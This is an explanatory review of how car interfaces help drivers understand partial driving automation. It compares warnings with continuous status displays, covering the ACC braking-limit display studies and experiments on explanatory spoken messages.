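# Designing car interfaces that help drivers understand automated driving features

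## What a driver has to understand about a car that partly drives itself

Partly automated cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey, but they still need a human driver to supervise them or take over. The interface of such a car is everything through which the driver learns what the automation is doing: the display behind the steering wheel, warning sounds, spoken messages, the feel of the steering and, in a wider sense, the owner's manual and the feature's marketing name. Designers of these interfaces want drivers to understand what the automation cannot do. They can design the car to tell drivers what to do when they need to act, or to keep drivers informed throughout so that they can anticipate when they will need to act. A car can do both, but the two approaches fail in different ways, and much of the research on these interfaces concerns that difference.

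### Who does what on a motorway trip

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the six levels usually used to describe driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows to keep a set gap behind a vehicle ahead, makes a car Level 1. A car that also keeps itself in its lane is Level 2, partial automation. Most driving automation on the market is Level 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). One example is Ford's BlueCruise, which drivers were using in two fatal crashes. Level 3, conditional automation, is newer. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) names Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in 2022, as the first fully certified Level 3 system.

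Suppose a driver joins a motorway in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, and switches on the Level 2 function. The car now holds its speed and stays in its lane, but the driver still has to watch the road. At roadworks some miles on, old lane markings show through the new ones, and the car begins to follow the wrong line. No alarm sounds, because the software has not detected the mistake, so the driver has to notice it and steer. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure, meaning that the system fails without a takeover request, the alert for a driver to resume control. The paper suggests that silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than announced ones, and more critical for safety.

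Later the traffic thickens into a slow queue, the situation the manufacturer designed the Level 3 function for, and the driver switches that function on. Now the car also monitors the road. *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains that the system performs the driving task under specific conditions, and the human must stay ready to step in when it issues a takeover request. Until then the driver may do something else, and many do, but a driver absorbed in another task loses track of the traffic and responds more slowly to the request. When the queue clears, the car issues a takeover request, and from then on either the Level 2 function is running or no automation is.

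A car's advertised level of automation stays the same throughout a trip, but the driver's job can change several times. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction* therefore proposes the term "dynamic operational level of automation" for a level that rises and falls as functions switch on and off, and argues that it matters more for day-to-day safety than the fixed SAE level. The fixed levels do not seem to help drivers much either. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, cites a 2018 survey by Seppelt and colleagues in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had difficulty with the levels in between, which are the ones now in use on the road.

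### Mental models, and three ways for them to be wrong

A driver's mental model is what they believe about how the system works, which lets them predict what it will and will not do. *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026), following the psychologist Donald Norman, defines it as an internal representation of what automation can and cannot do. The model need not be technical. A driver who believes that "it follows the car in front, and if there is no car in front it just goes" can predict much of what the car will do, even if they know nothing about radar.

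A driver may be mistaken about which mode is on. In the example, the driver brushes the brake pedal, the lane function drops out while a small green icon turns grey, and the driver still believes the car is steering. Mode awareness means knowing which automated functions are on and which tasks remain the driver's. Researchers call a failure of this awareness "mode confusion", a term Sarter and Woods used in the 1990s in work on aircraft cockpits. A simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues, which Novakazi reviews, found that drivers confuse two driving modes mainly during transitions between them. Some drivers are unsure even which functions their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues call knowing this "ownership awareness".

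A driver may instead know that the Level 2 function is on but be wrong about what it can handle. Every system has operating limits, and drivers cannot rely on it in conditions beyond them, such as a sharp bend or a stopped vehicle approached at high speed. For example, a driver may wrongly count on the car to brake for a stationary queue because it has braked smoothly for moving cars all morning.

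The remaining error is about who is responsible for a task. A driver can know the mode and its limits but still believe that the car will warn them before a limit matters, so they don't need to watch for it. That belief is roughly right at Level 3 but false at Level 2, and the roadworks case shows the consequences. Drivers can also make the opposite mistake. Novakazi describes an on-road study in Gothenburg in which 16 people rode in a car that offered both Level 2 and Level 3. Many saw no point in having two modes because they thought they were responsible for supervision throughout. This mistake is much safer, but it removes most of the reason for having Level 3.

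People often confuse mental models with trust and situation awareness. Trust is a readiness to depend on the system, and it may not match what the driver knows. One driver may know that the car does not detect stopped vehicles well and still feel at ease after a thousand uneventful trips, while another may understand the system perfectly and refuse to use it. Trust and mental models do influence each other, however. Novakazi cites work by Lee and See, who found that a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour can cause distrust. Situation awareness is an understanding of what is around the car at the moment, what it means and what will happen next, whereas a mental model is mostly knowledge that the driver carries from one trip to the next. A driver looking at a phone can have an excellent mental model and not know that a lorry is blocking the lane. A bad model impairs situation awareness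 even in a driver who is watching the road, because the driver sees the lorry and wrongly predicts that the car will brake.

Overreliance means depending on the system for something it cannot reliably do. Any of these faults can lead to it, so the term describes a behaviour without identifying its cause. In a fatal crash in May 2016, neither a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot nor its driver braked, and American investigators wrote of the driver's "inattention due to overreliance". Novakazi comments that such a finding should prompt further inquiry into what the driver believed about the car that made inattention seem reasonable.

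### Where drivers get their ideas

While the car is moving, drivers learn about the automation from the icons and small picture of the road on the instrument panel, and from chimes and spoken messages, which reach them when they are looking elsewhere. They also learn from the steering wheel, which may resist or go slack, and from whether the car brakes early and gently or late and hard. Before the first trip, they learn from the manual, the advertising, and the name of the feature, which buyers use to infer how much it does.

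Novakazi distinguishes between general and applied mental models, following a 2020 model by Seppelt and Victor. Drivers first build a general model from manuals and marketing, which gives them a rough grasp of what the system is for and the rules for operating it. With use, they build an applied model of what the car does in specific conditions, such as on a particular road in the rain. The general model is often too vague to guide a decision at speed, and the applied model can contradict it. A driver may read and accept a manual's warning about stopped vehicles, then commute for six months without encountering that situation.

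Drivers also make little use of manuals because they find them too technical and abstract, according to studies that Novakazi reviews. They therefore learn mainly from the car's behaviour, which gives them a biased picture, because a system that works well nearly all the time gives them almost no experience of its limits. In Novakazi's two on-road studies with first-time users, the less drivers had to do, the more capable they believed the car to be, and they extended that belief to its ability to predict what other traffic would do. Media reports, friends' opinions and the state of the law also shaped their expectations, sometimes lowering them.

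Evidence is mixed on whether the display corrects drivers' misunderstandings. Novakazi cites a 2021 review by Kim and colleagues that found conflicting results on whether the interface helps when control passes between car and driver. In Novakazi's own interviews, owners found information about the automation's status relevant, but it could mislead them when it contradicted what they had seen the car do. For example, an icon may show that the lane function is active while the car is drifting, without explaining why.

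### Telling the driver what to do, or showing what is going on

An action cue signals what the driver should do now, such as the words "take the wheel", a brake symbol or a vibrating seat. Status information shows what the system is doing, what it detects or what it is close to failing at, and leaves the decision to the driver. At the roadworks, an action cue would be a chime with a picture of two hands on a wheel, while status information would be a drawing of the lane in which the left-hand line has begun to flicker.

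The action cue is quick because it spares the driver the step from understanding a problem to choosing a response, and it works for someone who knows nothing about the system. But it depends on the system detecting the problem, which does not happen in a silent failure. Status information takes more effort, since the driver has to look at it, interpret it and decide what to do, but it can show signs of trouble before the system has identified a problem. *From Awareness to Intent* makes this case for a continuous, forward-looking display of what the car detects and which manoeuvre it plans. A display of how close adaptive cruise control (ACC) is to its limits applies the same idea.

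The classic comparison of status and command displays comes from aviation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, studied in-flight icing. Ice can collect on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the rear, and pilots cannot always see it. Its location matters because the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and pulls it up to recover from a tailplane stall. The experimenters divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. The baseline group had no decision aid, the second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed what to do about it.

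Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a paper from the wider project on which Sarter worked, reports that eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none, and that the information on the displays was right 70% of the time.

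Both displays improved on the baseline when the information was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. Bragg and colleagues report a stall frequency of 30% in the baseline condition, about 18% with accurate information and about 89% with inaccurate information. If these are rates per icing encounter, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to a stall in about 39% of encounters (0.7 × 18.08 + 0.3 × 88.89), which is worse than having no aid. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the groups were small and Bragg and colleagues give one set of figures for both displays, but it shows how much harm a minority of wrong answers can do once people have begun to follow them.

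Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information did particular harm when it came as a command, and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing condition. Commands may do more harm because a pilot told to pull up has little to check, while one who reads "ice on the tail" still has to think about the tail and may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as if it had ice there. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the decision aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues draw a more balanced conclusion from the same experiment. They write that a command may be preferable for an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They favour the status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

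Five years later, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence in its own ability. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and more often reversed their first response when that response was not working. The updated confidence reading gives pilots a way to tell good advice from bad in each case, which an overall reliability figure does not.

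*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent experiment with a similar lesson. Eight pilots had to find short, safe routes around bad weather with three displays: a plain map, an advisory display that proposed one route, and a constraint display that showed the range of possible routes and left the choice to the pilot. The software behind the last two considered only routes with at most one turn per leg, and it could not handle some situations. In those situations, pilots made the best decision 6 times out of 16 with the advisory display and 14 times out of 16 with each of the other two. The experiment is therefore better evidence that advice can do harm than that richer information helps. The pilots still preferred the advisory display, most strongly in the situations where it served them worst, so a designer who relied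 only on users' ratings would have chosen it.

How far this applies to cars is debatable. Pilots have long training and often a little time to respond, while a driver may have no training in the system and only two seconds. A driver also has to look away from the road to study a display. The most common action cue in a car is a prompt to take over, which is rarely the wrong thing to do. The weakness is that the cue may never come, and a driver who has learned to wait for the chime will keep waiting even at roadworks. This failure differs from following a bad command, but it comes from much the same habit of relying on the system to decide when something is wrong.

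### Finding out what drivers believe

Researchers cannot observe a driver's mental model directly, and each method of studying it misses something. Questionnaires are cheap and reach many people. Novakazi's cross-study analysis includes an online survey of about 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China, which showed that people often used assistance systems on roads and in weather the systems were not designed for. The survey could not show whether they did so from ignorance or knowingly accepted the risk. Questionnaires that test knowledge are usually scored by the proportion of correct answers, which *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists among the shortcomings of earlier work. Two drivers can both score 90% even if one missed a question about a button and the other missed a question about stopped vehicles. A true-or-false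 question also introduces the idea it tests, so a driver who had never thought about stopped vehicles has a one-in-two chance of guessing the correct answer.

Interviews let drivers explain the system in their own words, which can reveal beliefs that a questionnaire would miss. For *Some Characteristics of Mental Models of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Nees, Sharma and Herwig (2021) held semi-structured interviews, which cover prepared topics but allow follow-up questions, about ACC, lane keeping and Level 2 systems. They found gaps in drivers' understanding of the hardware, the software and the systems' limits. Feedback from the interface, or the lack of it, had shaped drivers' mental models, as had the limitations they had encountered on the road. Some drivers also saw a purpose in features that the designers had probably chosen arbitrarily. This matters for display design because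 drivers who believe a colour or a delay is there for a reason will make predictions from it.

The weakness of interviews is that they can lead people to produce a theory on the spot. A driver who has never wondered how the car detects lane markings will come up with an explanation when a researcher asks, and it is hard to know whether the driver believed it before the question or whether it has any influence at 110 km/h. Nees and colleagues present their study as descriptive. Their results suggest that mental models will affect behaviour, but interviews cannot establish this or show how common a given error is among drivers in general.

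Prediction tasks come closer to the definition. The researcher shows a driver a scene, such as a video of a bend or a traffic queue, and asks what the car will do next. This tests whether the driver can use the knowledge, not just recite it. But being asked tells the driver that something is about to happen, and the driver answers with full attention and nothing else to do. On the road, the hard part is often recognising when to make a prediction.

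The remaining method is to let the automation fail, in a simulator or on a test track, and see what the driver does. Where the technology does not exist yet or is too dangerous to try, researchers use a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls the car while the participant believes it is driving itself. Novakazi used such cars on public roads in San Francisco and Gothenburg to watch and interview first-time users, without staging failures. Drivers' behaviour at a failure is what matters for safety, and it does not depend on how well they answer questions, but it is also the hardest evidence to interpret. A driver who does not brake for a stopped lorry may have believed that the car would, may have been looking away, or may have known the limit and expected a warning first, while one who brakes may just be nervous. The surprise also works only once, because participants expect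 another failure after the first. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to record what drivers believed before the failure and where they were looking when it happened.

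## A display that shows how close cruise control is to its limits

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) slows the car by easing off the accelerator and then braking, but it can use only part of the car's braking force. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than ACC can, the system brakes as hard as its software allows, but the gap still shrinks. Nothing has malfunctioned and the car is slowing as usual, so the driver may take a while to notice that it isn't slowing enough.

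Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee, engineers at the University of Iowa, designed a display to make that shortfall visible before it becomes dangerous. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (2007) describes the design and its first test. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study by Nilsson in which drivers using ACC approached a queue of stopped vehicles and failed to intervene because they believed the system would handle it. They also point out that an ACC failure is hard to see because the gap and the closing speed often change gradually, and the early changes may be too small for a driver to perceive.

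### The arithmetic of a braking limit

Suppose a car is closing at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a slower car that holds a constant speed. To avoid a collision, it has to lose the whole 15 m/s before it uses up the gap. The steady braking this takes is

needed deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

At a gap of 60 m, the needed deceleration is 225 ÷ 120, or about 1.9 m/s². It rises to 2.8 m/s² at 40 m and 3.75 m/s² at 30 m. If ACC can brake at no more than 3 m/s², the needed deceleration reaches that limit at a gap of 37.5 m. If ACC starts braking any later, the driver has to brake as well.

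The braking needed rises with the square of the closing speed, so a faster approach reaches the system's braking limit much sooner. A car closing at 30 m/s, as it might on a stationary queue, needs 150 m to stay within that limit, four times as far as a car closing at 15 m/s.

The three figures describe a car that has not yet begun to slow, perhaps because ACC has only just detected the vehicle ahead. If the car started braking at 1.9 m/s² at 60 m and held that rate, the needed deceleration would stay at 1.9 m/s². It rises only while the car is braking less than it needs to, so displaying it would help a driver see whether ACC is braking hard enough yet.

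A warning lamp set to light at the limit and a continuous display would give the driver different information during this approach:

| Gap | Deceleration needed | Warning lamp | Continuous display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.9 m/s² | Off | 63% of the limit |
| 40 m | 2.8 m/s² | Off | 94% of the limit, and rising |
| 30 m | 3.75 m/s² | On | 125% of the limit |

The lamp is off at 60 m, where ACC has plenty of braking in reserve, and still off at 40 m, where it has almost none. It comes on at 37.5 m, which at this closing speed is 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver watching the continuous display could have seen the reading climb for 1.5 seconds before the lamp came on.

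A designer could set the lamp to light sooner, say at 80% of the limit. It would then come on at about 47 m and give the driver roughly 0.6 seconds more. But it would also light on many approaches that ACC would have handled without help, and a driver who sees this happen often may stop taking the lamp seriously. A continuous display needs no threshold, but the driver has to judge how close to the limit is too close.

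The formula gives the deceleration that brings the two cars to the same speed just as their bumpers touch. If the designer wants 10 m to spare, the required deceleration at 40 m rises to 3.75 m/s², which is too much for the system. If the car ahead is also braking, its deceleration has to be added. At 60 m, a car ahead that slows at 2 m/s² raises the requirement from 1.9 to 3.9 m/s². A display therefore has to recalculate continuously, and a safe distance that a driver has memorised holds for only one closing speed.

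### What the display drew

Seppelt and Lee used ecological interface design, a method that had been successful in fields such as the control of industrial plants. The designer works out which physical constraints govern a task and then draws them, so that the operator can see how much room is left without having to calculate it. For following another car, Seppelt and Lee chose three quantities:

- Time headway is the gap divided by the driver's own speed.
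- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.
- Range rate is the closing speed itself.

These quantities controlled a single yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen. Headway set its vertical position, so the shape sank as the driver got closer to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision set its height, so it grew taller as a collision came nearer, and range rate set its width. While the driver's car was catching up or matching speeds, the shape was a triangle, like a yield sign. When the vehicle ahead pulled away, it became a trapezoid, which Seppelt and Lee meant to look harmless. In a fast approach, the driver saw the triangle sink and grow, much as a real object looms when it comes closer.

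Dashed lines on the screen marked the limits. One, near the bottom, stood for a headway of 1.5 seconds. Two slanting lines marked the limit of ACC's braking, which was 0.28 g (about 2.75 m/s²) in this system. Once the triangle grew past them, upwards or sideways, ACC could not brake any harder. The lines never moved, because the limit was fixed, but the triangle approached them at varying speeds.

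In the example above, if the driver is travelling at 30 m/s, the headway falls from 2 seconds at 60 m to 1 second at 30 m, and the time to collision falls from 4 seconds to 2. The triangle keeps its width, doubles in height and drops below the 1.5-second line. A triangle's area is half its width times its height, so if width stands for closing speed and height for closing speed divided by gap, the area is closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, which is the braking formula for the needed deceleration. This holds only if both scales are linear, and the dashed lines are a cruder check because they apply to height and width separately. But the link between area and deceleration helps explain why a driver could read the shape as a gauge of danger without knowing the quantities behind it.

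The display also had to show when its information was unreliable. As rain grew heavier, the yellow faded to pale yellow and then to grey. The shape froze when the rain blocked the radar altogether, and jumped to its new position when the signal came back.

This is status information, whereas a discrete warning is an action cue or something close to one. Designers who favour warnings follow what Seppelt and Lee call display by exception, in which the screen alerts the driver only when the automation fails and needs immediate attention. The argument for it is that constant information distracts people from driving. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2008), in *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies*, studied such alerts in a simulator with 60 drivers. The alert came when a situation required more braking than ACC could supply, and it combined an icon with a sound,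 a vibrating seat, a pulse of the brakes or all three.

Seppelt and Lee oppose display by exception, which alerts drivers only when ACC fails, mainly because it limits what drivers can learn. With a continuous display, drivers see how ACC behaves in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies, and can learn to associate certain patterns with trouble ahead. A warning lamp lights only at the moment of failure, so drivers who have never had a failure learn nothing from it.

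### A first test against no display

In the 2007 experiment, Seppelt and Lee randomly assigned 24 drivers in a stationary simulator to drive with or without the display. Each driver made four 20-minute trips, two of them with an ACC system modelled on that of a 2004 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. In an earlier study, *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, Seppelt, Lees and Lee had found that drivers relied on ACC more in heavy traffic than in rain, and then responded more slowly when the vehicle ahead braked. The 2007 experiment used the same two driving conditions.

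In the traffic trips, the vehicle ahead braked at 0.75 to 0.91 g for up to a second, around three times as hard as ACC could. A driver who left ACC on throughout would have faced 44 of these events in one trip. The mildest were barely perceptible, while the most severe cut the headway from 1.5 to 0.9 seconds if the driver did nothing. In the rain trips, the radar lost the vehicle ahead for half a second to about five seconds, and the car sped up because ACC detected nothing in front of it.

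The experimenters told both groups that ACC could brake at no more than 0.28 g. They told the display group that the shape showed speed and distance, and pointed out the dashed lines, but did not explain what the lines meant. Since both groups knew the limit, any advantage of the display had to come from seeing how close the car was to that limit. Without the display, a driver who knows the limit still cannot tell whether a situation needs braking of 0.2 g or 0.4 g.

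In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner, and their reaction time stayed about the same however severe the failure was. Drivers without it reacted more slowly as the failures got worse. The display group had no collisions and the other group had five, a difference that Seppelt and Lee report as statistically significant. But their test counts each collision as a separate event, and five collisions among a dozen or so people could include several by the same driver, so the reaction times and headways are firmer evidence.

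Seppelt and Lee also looked at how drivers took over from ACC. They sorted 163 interventions into eight clusters, using measures such as time to collision and how hard the driver braked, and classed four clusters as safe and four as unsafe. One safe cluster contained proactive interventions in traffic, made before the car ahead braked hardest. Drivers with the display made eight of the ten traffic interventions in that cluster, which is the main evidence for the paper's claim that the display led drivers to disengage ACC proactively.

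Across all interventions, however, the display had no statistically significant effect on the proportion that were safe. The traffic figures add up to 15 safe interventions out of 49 with the display and 9 out of 40 without it, so about two-thirds of the interventions in traffic came late with the display. The display seems to have made late braking quicker more reliably than it made drivers act early. Quicker late braking improves safety, but less than anticipation does.

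In rain, the display made no measurable difference to how drivers responded to failures. One reason is that most drivers had sensibly switched ACC off, so the two groups together produced only 46 brake responses. Seppelt and Lee also attribute this to the design, because the fading colour made it harder to see that the shape had frozen. Drivers also couldn't check the display against the brake lights ahead, as they could in traffic, because the failures in rain had nothing to do with what the other vehicle was doing.

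Seppelt and Lee's experiment showed that a display of the limit was better than no display, at least for braking limits. They also concluded that "informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers", but the experiment could not establish this because neither group had a warning.

### A second test against warnings

Seppelt pursued the question in a 2009 University of Iowa dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*. Its central hypothesis is that continuous feedback, by showing how the automation's performance is changing relative to its limits, gives people accurate mental models and trust that matches what the system can do. Seppelt counts both overreliance and failing to use automation that would do better than manual control as inappropriate reliance, so a display that frightened drivers into switching ACC off altogether would be a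 failure. The 2007 display did not have this effect, since drivers in both groups kept ACC on about two-thirds of the time outside the failure periods.

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports two experiments in a fixed-base simulator with 48 drivers. The first compared ACC that gave discrete warnings with ACC that continuously showed its state relative to its operating limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on ACC more appropriately, responded proactively to failures more often, and understood the system better.

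The second experiment compared visual, auditory, and combined versions of the continuous interface. The combined version performed best, probably because the sound reaches a driver who is looking at the road, while the picture gives more detail to one who glances down. Seppelt and Lee conclude that how much looking and thinking a continuous display requires depends largely on which senses it uses and how complex its images or sounds are.

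The benefit for proactive responses may come partly from getting information earlier rather than continuously, because a warning that comes at the limit cannot prompt a driver to act before it. A lamp that turns amber at 80% of the limit and red at 100% would be a tougher comparison for the continuous display. The finding about understanding is harder to explain by timing, because it concerns what drivers know about the system and not how soon they brake. It is also more important for designers who want drivers to anticipate limits.

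### Whether cars should inform drivers instead of alerting them

The stronger version of Seppelt and Lee's recommendation is that designers should make automated systems "inform instead of alert" drivers. The weaker version is that displays should describe how the automation is behaving in the current situation "rather than simply alert" drivers to failures. Their experiments support the weaker version better. The 2019 experiment compared continuous information with warnings, so it doesn't show whether drivers would do best with both.

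The alert is worth keeping. In a study of early buyers of cars with ACC, published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, only one driver failed to respond to the system's alerts when critical events exceeded its limits. But only two participants knew that the ACC in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. The alerts had not taught the others about this limit, one of the most dangerous in a system they used regularly. If the ACC did not detect a stopped vehicle, it would give no alert.

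A continuous display could take the driver's eyes off the road. Seppelt and Lee tested for extra workload in 2007 by having drivers listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions about them. Drivers with the display answered faster, with no loss of accuracy. In rain, they took 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 without the display. In traffic, the times were 3.2 and 4.5 seconds, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The display seems to have freed some attention, presumably because drivers no longer had to work so hard to judge the gap to the car ahead.

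This does not settle whether the display distracts drivers, because the restaurant task used hearing and speech and so did not compete with the display for the driver's eyes. The experiment measured braking, headway and answers, but not where drivers looked. The screen sat about 11 degrees below their line of sight, and the main visual task was to follow one vehicle. On a real road, a driver studying a triangle may miss a pedestrian or a car in the next lane, hazards unrelated to ACC's braking limit.

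Conveying some of the information through sound or touch reduces how much drivers have to look at, but can cause other problems. *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control, lane deviation* describes an attempt to give truck drivers continuous sounds that blend with engine and wind noise, which were meant to be less irritating than repeated beeps. Drivers disliked the idea of constant extra sound in the cab. Touch may be more acceptable. Krueger developed a continuous tactile signal of how soon a hazard would reach the car, and in a simulator it made driving substantially safer than driving without assistance. Users also easily understood a version that conveyed how uncertain the signal was. These results support continuous signals in general, but Krueger's signal conveyed the hazard rather than the automation's ability to deal with it, and the study did not compare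 it with warnings, as Seppelt and Lee did with their display.

The same is true of *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, which applies Seppelt and Lee's argument to a version of ACC that works in stop-and-go traffic. Its continuous display resembles a radar screen and is meant to help drivers notice when the system has detected a new vehicle ahead. Drivers could see what ACC was following, but not how much harder it could brake.

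The 2007 simulator experiment may have overstated or understated the display's benefit. Drivers earned a bonus for keeping a headway of 1.5 seconds, which gave them a reason to watch the gap closely, and they experienced dozens of failures in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee argue that the experiment probably understates the benefit. When automation rarely fails, people stop checking it, so a reminder of its limits would be most useful then. But they may also stop checking the display, and the visual version only helps drivers who look at it.

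A fixed-base simulator also leaves out the feeling of braking. In a real car, the driver is pushed against the seat belt as ACC brakes harder, which gives a rough, continuous signal of how much of its available braking the system is using. The display may therefore add less on the road than it did in the laboratory. However, the display shows the difference between how hard the car is braking and how hard it needs to brake, and the driver can feel only the actual braking.

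The most serious restriction is that Seppelt and Lee chose a limit that a computer can calculate. The manufacturer knows how hard ACC can brake, and the radar measures the gap and the closing speed. Many other limits cannot be expressed as a formula. In *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, which draws partly on a survey of 1,822 Swedish drivers about assistance systems, Klingegård and Larsson name bad weather and bright light as limits that drivers are rarely told about.

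Even for the braking limit, the calculation is only as good as the radar data, and the display uses the same radar as ACC. In the rain trips, the display faltered at the same moments as ACC. The problem would be worse if ACC did not recognise a stationary lorry as an obstacle. The display would have no vehicle to measure, so it would draw no triangle and look the same as on a clear road. A driver who had learned to trust the triangle might then assume there was nothing to brake for.

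## Messages that say what the car is doing and messages that say why

A spoken message has room for only a few words, which can describe what the car is doing ("car is braking") or why ("obstacle ahead"). In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared the two kinds of message in a driving simulator at Stanford University, and researchers still build on their experiment.

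### One braking car with four messages

The driver steered, accelerated and braked as usual, but when debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared, the simulated car braked by itself. About a second before the braking, a voice with a neutral American accent gave a message. Koo and colleagues divided 64 students, half of them women, into four groups that differed only in what they heard:

- nothing
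- "Car is braking"
- "Obstacle ahead"
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Each student drove for about half an hour on a 12 km course that covered city streets, suburbs and a motorway. The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 10, how well words such as "anxious" and "frustrated" described their feelings and how well words such as "helpful" and "reliable" described the car.

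Only the road-edge measure differed between the groups. Drivers who heard "car is braking" ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence. Drivers who heard only the reason, "obstacle ahead", did about as well as drivers who heard nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that "car is braking" does harm on its own than that explanations help. According to the paper's abstract, giving reasons led to better driving, but this is true only in comparison with "car is braking" alone, not with no message.

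Even this result is statistically fragile. The reported test statistic, F(1, 60) = 6.92, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, but a common correction for testing six measures would require a p-value below about 0.008.

Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car more favourably. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best but felt worst, while those who heard only the reason, "obstacle ahead", felt best. The printed scores for feelings are 15.57 with both and 11.75 with the reason alone. These look like sums of three ratings of negative words, so a higher score would be worse, although the paper describes the scale as running the other way. On that reading, the average rating of a negative word was 5.2 out of 10 with both and 3.9 with the reason alone.

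### Why the safest drivers liked their message least

Koo and colleagues attribute the bad feelings to overload, because the full sentence makes the driver think about both the car and the road just when a hazard has appeared. They did not measure mental load, so this is an interpretation, but the timing makes it plausible. The sentence's seven words take more than two seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and the car began to brake after about one second, so drivers would have felt the brakes before they heard the word "obstacle".

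One of the researchers' explanations for the poor driving with "car is braking" is that the message makes the car seem to be in charge. A driver who hears only that the car is acting may become passive and neglect the steering, even though the car controlled only the brakes. Another explanation is that drivers who hear about braking without a reason wonder what the car is braking for. The experiment cannot separate the two because it recorded neither where drivers looked nor what they believed.

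Drivers can dislike a message and still drive better when they receive it, because the rating reflects how the interruption felt and the road-edge count reflects how they steered. The unpleasantness may even be part of the benefit, since a slightly alarmed driver has a reason to watch the road.

In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a more recent simulator study, Wang tested 39 people and found that they preferred more information, although it might slow their response to road hazards. Koo had found the opposite, that drivers disliked the fuller message but drove better with it. As with the helicopter displays, people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they perform.

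### What a driver could learn from each message

The message "Car is braking" describes an event that the driver is about to feel anyway. A driver who hears it ten times learns that the car sometimes brakes by itself. "Obstacle ahead" gives the cause, so the driver can learn that the car brakes for things in the road. Knowing this could help the driver predict what the car will do on a later trip, even with the voice switched off.

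Koo and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. Each student heard one type of message throughout a single test drive, and the questionnaire asked about feelings and opinions, not about how the braking worked. To measure carry-over, an experimenter would need to add a second drive without messages or ask drivers to predict whether the car will brake in new scenes.

The closest evidence comes from race-track driving in a simulator. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), 41 people drove before and after watching an automated driving coach explain what it was doing. The coaching taught novices some performance driving, and how much they gained depended on the type of information and whether they heard or saw it. Explanations can therefore change what people do after they stop receiving them. But these participants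 learned to drive better themselves, which is different from learning what an automated system cannot handle.

A rule that does carry over may also be too broad. As with any alert, the system can't announce an obstacle it has missed, so ten correct announcements can lead drivers to believe that the car detects obstacles in general. A message can teach drivers about a limit only if it mentions one, as "lane markings unclear" does, and the system must first detect that it is in difficulty. Displays of the system's confidence have a similar purpose.

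### Before or after the manoeuvre

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied when an automated car explained its actions. Thirty-two people each experienced four versions of the car in a simulator: one gave no explanation, one explained before acting, one explained afterwards, and one explained and then asked for approval. According to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, the situations included a police vehicle approaching and a vehicle stopped on the shoulder. People trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when it explained before acting. Timing made no difference to anxiety or mental workload.

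The car in this study needed no supervision, so higher trust meant greater willingness to be driven. In a Level 2 car, greater trust is an improvement only if the driver previously trusted the system too little. Du and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Körber and others in which explanations came after a takeover request. Trust did not rise significantly, but drivers felt that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had measured only trust. However, drivers' feeling that they understand a system is weaker evidence of understanding than correctly predicting what it will do.

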